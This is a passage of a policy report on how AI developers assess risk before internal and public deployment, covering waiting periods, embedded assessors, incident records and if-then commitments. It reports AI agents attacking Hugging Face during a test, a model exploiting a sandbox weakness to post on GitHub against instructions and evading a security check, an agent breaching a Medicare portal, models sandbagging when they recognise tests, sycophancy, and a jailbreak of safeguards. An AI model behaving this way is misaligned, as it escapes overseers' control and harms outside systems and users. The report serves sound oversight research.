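These rules begin earlier than METR's 2025 minimum, which was to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Even meeting that minimum would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, because the agents attacked it during a test. Developers need to contain a model before they can safely evaluate it.

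OpenAI announced the rules 22 months after METR's warning and after several incidents, so it learned partly by responding to harm. It could do so because the harm had been limited. Someone who thinks the next escape would also be minor could reasonably call this a success for learning from incidents, but OpenAI could not have guaranteed in advance that the harm would be limited.

### Risk reports on internal use

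Delaney and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in the report that this use is safe. They organise the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

| Source of danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that misbehaves | Skill at software and AI research; ability to reason covertly | Results of tests that tempt it to misbehave; records of past misbehaviour | Its tasks and permissions; the quality of monitoring |
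| A disloyal employee | How much more the internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do | Staff vetting; past security violations | Who has access; logs; defences against manipulation |

Since deliberate harm requires capability, motive and opportunity, a developer can defend its use of a model by showing that one of them is missing. A very capable model with doubtful motives may still be safe if it can't reach anything important. But a company that wants a model to automate research has to give it access to code and computing power, which increases its opportunities. The argument for safety then depends more on the model's motives, which are hard to test if the model can detect when it is being watched.

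The developer could publish a summary of the evidence about its models. Delaney and colleagues would have it send the evidence about employees to regulators confidentially, because a description of the company's defences might help someone get around them.

The company's own staff would write these reports. A company under pressure to use a model quickly may overrate its own monitoring, and a regulator who has only the report can't easily tell if it has.

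### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work in a developer's offices, with access similar to an employee's. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models remotely, which lets them learn how a model responds but not whether the company monitors all its agents or whether anyone reads the alerts. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat-processing plants.

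There have been a few trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

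Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators continuously examine the monitoring of agents, the limits on what agents can do, and the models' alignment. The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work and would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not criticism, and the evaluators would state whether the removed information affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually, in some cases, to a government.

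Companies worry that visiting evaluators will learn trade secrets, find something that leads to a lawsuit, or take up employees' time. Vetting and supervision can reduce the risk of leaks, and standard contracts can save time. The legal risk is harder to remove, because the evaluators are there to find problems.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. Apollo had argued for embedded evaluators seven weeks earlier, while preparing to become one, so it had a stake in the idea. Even so, its point about Hugging Face is sound. A more serious limitation is that the companies still control much of what the public learns. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's assessment.

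### Waiting periods

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights. For a fixed number of days, the company could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. A legislature would first set the wait at 10 days and might raise it in stages to 90. The wait might need to grow because some problems take longer to find as models improve, such as those that appear in large groups of agents or on very long tasks.

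The fingerprint would let the auditor confirm that the model in use was the one on file, without seeing the weights. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one checkpoint for one purpose, such as stopping a model that was already causing damage.

Wang would let the developer keep training during the wait. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. They would also keep finding better methods during the pause and apply them all at once when training resumed, which could produce a sudden jump that leaves little warning.

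In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a narrower wait. He wants a law that would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend the period. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports a wait but wants the public to have the model during it.

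| Proposal | Length of wait | What the company may not do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Use the model to improve later models |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | Use the model to improve later models |
| Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the checkpoint internally for anything but safety testing |
| Patel | At least 90 days of public use | Use the model to build its successor |
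| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | Nine months after training | Use the model in AI research and development |

A waiting period that covers only research on later models does little about theft or misuse by staff. Wang's version also restricts ordinary use by employees, but it allows testing, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### What would a wait cost?

Developers learn about safety by using their models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use among its methods, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits. In 2025 Anthropic's alignment researchers described a closely monitored rollout, including to the company's own researchers, as a second line of defence after their earlier checks. A model may behave well in an artificial test but badly on a real project that takes a week, and a company that doesn't allow its models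 to be used on real projects won't discover the problem.

Wang's rule only delays this evidence, and the company can simulate real work while it waits, as OpenAI did with Astra. Stix and colleagues suggest tiers of access, which would let a company start with a few employees and limited permissions. That seems better than going from no internal use to full use on day 61.

The wait also has to be long enough for the tests. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release. Anthropic's 14 days are about ten business days, half of what the code recommends.

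The usual objection is that waiting slows progress, because the company's researchers have to work with an older model. If a skill doubles every four months, a model that is 60 days older has about 70% of the new one's ability. If the skill doubles every two months, the older model has half. Waiting therefore sets researchers back more when progress is fast, which is also when safety testers have the most to catch up on.

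Several forecasters think the proposed waits are too short to make much difference. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Delays add up over successive models, but research continues with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months.

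Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a delay of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. Lifland expects a six-week pretraining delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He describes these estimates as very uncertain. Gould and Bostock's agreement with them is not independent confirmation, because they used a model from the AI Futures Project, to which Lifland belongs.

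If a careful company delays, a less careful rival could use those months to gain ground. A law would remove this problem among companies in one country, but not with their foreign rivals. If a country's companies were four months ahead of those rivals, a delay of 126 days would use up the whole lead. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement.

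The objection that a company that waits will fall behind its rivals is much stronger for a nine-month wait than for a two-week one. It also assumes that the company would gain nothing from waiting. If testers found that a model was sabotaging research, waiting would have kept the company from building its next model on corrupted work.

### Which checkpoint is a new model?

A developer may save hundreds of checkpoints during training and keep changing the model afterward. Requiring a new wait after every change would leave no time to use the model, but requiring one only for a new product name would let a company avoid the rule by calling each model an update.

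Wang would apply the rule to a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in the family became substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Models below a minimum capability would be exempt. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

Comparing each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait stops a company from avoiding a new wait by making many small improvements, because those improvements add up until they trigger one.

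Someone still has to decide what "substantially" means. When measurements are as uncertain as METR's recent time horizons, two models could differ a great deal without a clear difference in their test results. The rule could require several tests and count doubtful cases as new models. This would cause more false alarms, each leading to one unnecessary wait.

The wait also complicates safety repairs. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so a developer that corrected a flaw on day 50 would have a new checkpoint and, under Wang's wording, would have to start the wait again. It might prefer to leave a minor flaw unfixed. Wang's emergency exception covers repairs needed to stop an incident, but routine repairs would need their own shorter review.

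### Should the public get a model first?

A strict test before release can widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those everyone else knows about. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, warns against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. In November, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposed that companies use only publicly released models in their own research.

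Patel thinks the gap will grow by itself. To release a model, a company has to build filters and an interface, deal with lawyers and train the model for tasks its researchers don't need, such as designing slides. A company racing to automate its research may decide this is not worth the trouble. Patel would let the company take time to make a model safe for the public, but would not let it use the model to build a successor until the public had been using the model for at least 90 days.

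Patel argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a user who is trying to make a biological weapon, nobody should trust them to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. By this argument, a model too dangerous to release would be even more dangerous if the company used it for internal research.

The comparison works for a model that misbehaves on its own, but less well for misuse. A company can vet its employees and read their logs, but after release millions of strangers can try prompts until one gets past the safeguards. A model could therefore be safe enough for supervised research and still too easy for criminals to misuse. Patel's rule would also give a company a new reason to release early, because the 90 days would start only at release.

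### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks from developing and using those models. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify whether this includes a developer's own use of its models.

The word "development" suggests that duties begin before release. The code of practice that explains how to comply is clearer. It defines "use" to include use by the company that signs the code, counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, and requires protection against models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop or evaluate other models. But only signatories have promised to follow the code, and the code cannot extend the law.

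However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model it never sells falls outside the law, but a regulator could reply that a model that writes the training code for a commercial successor is essential to a product.

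Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. But a company planning its next model can't be sure a court would accept that reading. The laws of California and New York avoid the problem by explicitly requiring large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Amodei's proposed federal law would go further and require a risk assessment each time a company began training a new frontier model or using it internally.

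## What do tests miss, and what does use reveal?

A risk assessment is only as good as the tests behind it, whether a company runs them before its staff use a model or before the public does. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in the real world. Tests often overstate how useful a model will be at work, and they can also miss harm that appears once people use it.

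### Why tests and use differ

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, are often narrow. Many use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by a shortcut without the skill the test is meant to measure. Even a good medical exam doesn't show how a model will respond to a frightened patient who leaves out half the symptoms. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

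In another study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. This raised their error rate by 10–30 percentage points. The warmer models endorsed more conspiracy theories, for example, and gave more dangerous medical advice. But they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the warmth did no harm.

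A model can become more dangerous after release even if its weights don't change. *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), lists new tools, better prompting methods and software that turns a chatbot into an agent as possible causes. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now work without interruption, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company's original tests were accurate, but they were run under the lower limit.

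**Recognising a test.** Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In experiments, some models have also deliberately underperformed during evaluations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this error. The developer needs tests that look more like real work, or evidence from real work.

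A test that lasts an afternoon can't show how a year of daily conversations affects a lonely person. Some harms depend on how a model interacts with other organisations' systems, which a developer can't fully reproduce. A harm that affects one in a million users each week probably wouldn't appear in a trial with 10,000 people, but it would affect 500 people a week in a service with 500 million users.

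### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

ChatGPT had about that many weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. That month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

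OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks.

| Check before release | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests, mostly of help for malicious users, but also of answers about suicide and health | No result that stopped the launch |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
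| Conversations between the model and expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' unease outweighed good scores and satisfied users. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

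The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports, citing Bloomberg, that ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement.

By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

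OpenAI promised several changes to its checks:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts could block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- The company would improve its automated tests and user trials, and give more weight to what expert testers noticed.
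- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Better testing could probably have caught this problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that work into a release test. The company learned from use how much the problem mattered. It had not fully recognised how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

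The trial with real users also missed the problem. It measured things such as whether people liked the answers, and the model had already learned in training to write answers that people liked. A small release reveals a harm only if the company measures something that the harm would change.

### Claude Mythos Preview: tests that changed a release

A year later, Anthropic did restrict the release of a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its tests. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. According to its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, the first time it had done so for any model. Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small number of partners,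 to use in defending software.

This is a good example of what early assessment can achieve, because Anthropic restricted the model without waiting for an attack. But it did so voluntarily. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require the restriction, and another company with the same results could have sold the model to everyone.

The tests had weaknesses too. Anthropic admitted that it had found oversights late in the evaluation, which had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. The model had also mastered many of the tests with objective scores, so the company relied more on noisy trends and its staff's impressions. The hacking result was easier to trust than most, because an engineer can check whether an attack works.

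Use then confirmed the result. About 50 initial partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, many of which supply or run essential services such as power, water and healthcare. OpenAI, by contrast, never found comparable evidence to justify its caution in withholding GPT-2 in 2019.

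The company also wanted to make models this capable safe for ordinary customers. In the April announcement, which Willison quotes on his blog, it said it planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model. This order is sensible because a flaw in the safeguards does less damage when the model is weaker.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were now strong enough. Automatic filters passed risky questions, including most questions about biology and chemistry, to an older model. Anthropic accepted that the filters would also catch some harmless requests, and reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

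Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. By the rule of three, that result was consistent with a rate of up to three discoveries per 1,000 hours, and attackers can spend far more time on a popular model. AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Later in June, someone found a way around the safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut off access. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored Fable 5 after about two weeks.

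The tests of Mythos Preview's capabilities gave an accurate warning, while the tests of Fable 5's safeguards missed a weakness. This difference is to be expected, because testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by finding one way to make it succeed, but to show that safeguards work, they would have to rule out every way around them.

### The argument for gradual release

Some AI companies conclude that they should release models gradually and learn from each step. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as starting with few users and applications, then expanding access as monitoring increases confidence that the model is safe.

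OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company favours gradual release. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could prepare only by practising on weaker systems and treating them with exaggerated caution, as the company did with GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

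OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is some evidence that AI developers learn things from use that they would not have guessed. OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more recent example from inside the company. It describes a model that can work on one problem for a very long time and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored what happened. The model often kept looking for a way past technical restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

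In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the task instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, the model got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable on its own.

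OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Because OpenAI already knew about these situations, the result is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

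OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Its experience supports that claim, but the useful evidence came from a small group under close observation, so it supports limited use much more strongly than rapid public release.

The argument also depends on OpenAI's assumption that progress is fairly continuous. If a new model is far more capable than the last, its predecessor's record may reveal little about it, as with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI partly concedes this by calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

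### When does a small release limit harm?

Suppose a harm strikes each user independently with probability *p*, and a company releases its model to *n* people. The expected number of people harmed is *np*, and the chance that at least one case occurs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*).

This chance is never greater than *np*, the average number of people the trial would be expected to hurt. A company that waits for an injury to reveal the danger therefore has a 50% chance of discovering it only if it expects to hurt at least 0.5 people on average, and the actual figure is about 0.7. A smaller trial would hurt fewer people, but it would reduce the chance of discovering the danger through an injury by about the same proportion.

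The company can do much better by looking for warning signs that are more common than the harm itself. Suppose one user in a million would be seriously harmed, but one in 10,000 would have a conversation that a monitor could recognise as dangerous. A release to 30,000 people would then have a 95% chance of producing at least one such conversation and only a 3% chance of seriously harming anyone. Near misses are valuable in aviation for the same reason.

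Both calculations assume that harm grows with the number of users, which is true of bad advice but not of every danger.

| Danger | Does a small release limit the harm? | Can it reveal the danger in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery or bad advice | Yes, roughly in proportion to the number of users | Yes, if the company measures it |
| Dependence on a chatbot | Yes, while the release stays small | Not in a trial of a few weeks |
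| Help for criminals | Yes, if the company vets its users | Only partly, since vetted users rarely behave like criminals |
| An agent that breaks into outside systems | Not reliably, because one agent may be enough | Yes, if somebody is watching closely |
| Misuse of published weights | No, because people can copy and share them | Perhaps, but the company can't withdraw them |

Even a limited trial can affect outsiders. OpenAI quickly removed its model's unauthorised post from GitHub, but other people had already used the method in their own work. This was harmless and even helped them, but if the post had contained a stolen password or an attack method, the company could not have recalled that either.

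A company that keeps control of a model can choose how strongly to respond when problems appear. O'Brien and colleagues suggest blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature, forbidding certain uses or shutting the model down. Shutdown becomes harder once hospitals or emergency services depend on the model, so they recommend that companies agree on these powers with customers in advance and arrange fallback systems. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within a day partly because it had an earlier version ready to replace it.

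A restricted release also loses much of its value once a competitor offers something similar. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. By August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. Defenders therefore had to use their head start quickly. Finding flaws was no longer the slowest part of the work; Anthropic wrote that people now struggled to check, report and repair all the flaws such models could find.

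### What do incident counts measure?

Most experts seem to want evidence from both tests and incidents. Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 70–86% said the same of risk assessment before deployment. But Uuk and colleagues asked them to assume that companies carried out each measure well under competent regulators, and only about 8% of the experts worked in industry.

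The best-known public record of reported AI failures and harms is the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%.

That increase doesn't show that AI became 55% more harmful, because the count also depends on how much people use AI and how readily they report its failures. An incident that affected one person also counts the same as one that affected millions.

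The database is more useful for learning what kinds of failure occur than for measuring how common they are. A single well-documented case can show a developer that a test is missing.

### Do incidents trigger legal duties?

Responding to harm depends on incidents leading to action, such as an investigation, a report or a repair. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined whether this happens. They kept 480 of 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, covering 2020–2026 and excluding scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. They then used an automated search of the reports to find signs that companies had taken the steps set out in the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) or a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST.

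| What the study looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release, as in the EU AI Act | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| An official report of a serious incident, as in the EU AI Act | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which the duty would apply |
| An assessment of risks to personal data, as in the GDPR | Evidence in 0.4% of incidents |
| Withdrawal or suspension of the system, as in the NIST framework | Evidence in 57.5% of incidents |

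Companies often withdrew a system after an incident, usually under outside pressure, but there is little public evidence that they had been monitoring for problems. Companies' own monitoring revealed only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the rest.

These figures do not show that companies broke the law in most cases. The EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024, so it did not apply in 2020, and the sample also includes incidents outside Europe. A company may have monitored its system or assessed its risks without telling a journalist. For the GDPR, the researchers classified 92.2% of the relevant cases as having insufficient evidence.

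Their most striking result is also weaker than it looks. Among the incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% at least partly met the EU's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. But the study counted how an incident came to light as one of its signs of monitoring, so a company that discovered its own problem was likely to score well almost by definition. Mumtaz and colleagues add that companies detected few of the incidents themselves, and that problems companies find and fix quietly may never reach the database.

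The study is still useful evidence about what the public can see. If outsiders found nearly all the recorded incidents, a policy of responding to harm depends heavily on outsiders being able to see that harm.

### The Medicare breach

Even a company that knows about an incident may take a long time to report it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, 12 weeks later on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

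The public learned of the breach about two weeks later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. Albanese did not believe that it had accessed personal information, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026), and OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised, and that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

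The breach seems to have done little direct harm and could have been a useful lesson, but other people could not learn from it until they knew about it. OpenAI published its account of long-running models on 20 July, a month after the breach, without mentioning Medicare. It released Astra on 3 September, a week before it told the Australian agency about the breach. An Australian official judging the risk from OpenAI's agents that week would have lacked important evidence from the government's own systems.

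Such a delay can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. A company that fails to notice an intrusion needs better monitoring. If it notices but spends weeks investigating, it could send a short warning first and the details later. If it simply waits, a deadline with penalties may be the only remedy. The recipient can also be slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

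Late reports can also make recent months look safer than they were. A count of June 2026 incidents made at the end of August would have missed this one. Such delays are a particular problem when capabilities are growing quickly, because a skill that doubles every four months grows by about 60% in 12 weeks.

### Lawsuits over harm to minors

Courts respond even more slowly, but they can force a company to answer for harm that no regulator has addressed. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. In November 2025, 21 months after the boy's death, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January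 2026 it agreed to settle with his family and several others.

The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over several months. He had died in April, before OpenAI released the sycophantic update that it later withdrew. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the lawsuit.

Both companies changed their products before any court ruled on whether they were to blame, so lawsuits can influence companies without a verdict. A trial can also make public internal documents that no incident database contains. But a settlement usually ends the case before a court establishes what caused the harm, so other developers learn less from it.

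Testing before release might have revealed some of these dangers, but only with the right kind of test. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reliably refused the most dangerous questions about suicide but differed on less clear-cut ones. Testing a model on separate questions cannot show how it responds to a teenager who has confided in it every night for months. Developers can simulate such conversations and now have a strong reason to.

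## When do laws and company rules require assessment?

A developer can skip a test it has good reason to run, or run it and ignore a bad result. Some companies have therefore promised in advance how they will respond to test results, and some governments have turned parts of those promises into law.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a named capability, and to delay release or stop development if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

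Karnofsky's main example is a model that could give someone with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, such as 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare. The developer could release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help from it. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

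People who disagree about the danger can still accept this promise. Those who expect the capability next year expect safeguards to come with it, and those who think it will never come expect the developer to pay for little more than the tests.

The tests are the difficult part, because nobody can ask novices to make a real weapon. Karnofsky suggests substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless microbe, or a human expert could play a future AI model and advise novices by text message, to find out where advice helps most. The cheapest substitute is to ask the model questions about biology. A model that answers badly would probably be a poor adviser, but good answers don't prove that a model would be useful.

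The compromise therefore works best while models fail the easy tests. Once models pass them, the developer may not be able to tell whether the danger exists, and the two sides disagree again about what to do while this is uncertain.

### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic reached that point in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in all its earlier models. But in a trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

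Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that the model had done so. It released the model on 22 May with the stronger safeguards. Automatic filters checked prompts and answers for a narrow range of weapons-related content, and Anthropic paid people who found ways around them. It also introduced more than 100 security measures, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights fill a very large file, the limit would make them slower to steal and give the security team more time to notice.

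These precautions had fairly small drawbacks. In an earlier experiment with another Claude model, filters of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while blocking an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raising computing costs by about 24%. If Opus 4 was harmless, the false alarm did little damage. A company that had promised to withhold the model would have found it much harder to act on doubt. A developer can therefore use a sensitive trigger if the response is mild.

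### Can companies change their promises?

About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The filters were still a real improvement, but the change made Anthropic's own commitment easier to meet.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development. Its policy now separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

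OpenAI has also changed its rules. Karnofsky quotes an earlier version under which it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber capability it rated Critical, two levels above medium. That rating describes the model before safeguards, so the release does not directly contradict the old rule, but under that rule OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards had lowered the risk by two levels. Since April 2025 its framework has also allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

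A company can also leave the wording of its commitment unchanged but miss the deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety results until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking an international commitment to transparency. Google had described the first version as experimental.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes catching shifting standards by asking what conditions for a pause someone might have written in 2020. One might have been a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close, so on this reasoning companies should pause now. The essay identifies a real temptation to stop treating a capability as alarming once it arrives. But people in 2020 would have picked some wrong warning signs. In 2019, for instance,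 many would have chosen a model that could write convincing fake news, and GPT-2 turned out to be a false alarm.

Safety rules need some revision. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends releasing them early, while still imperfect, and improving them as companies do with products. The timing of a change helps show whether a company has learned something or is acting for convenience. Correcting a bad test after a failed experiment probably reflects learning, while loosening a standard days before it applies deserves more suspicion. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and thought regulation would have to replace those promises, perhaps from 2026.

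### Safety cases

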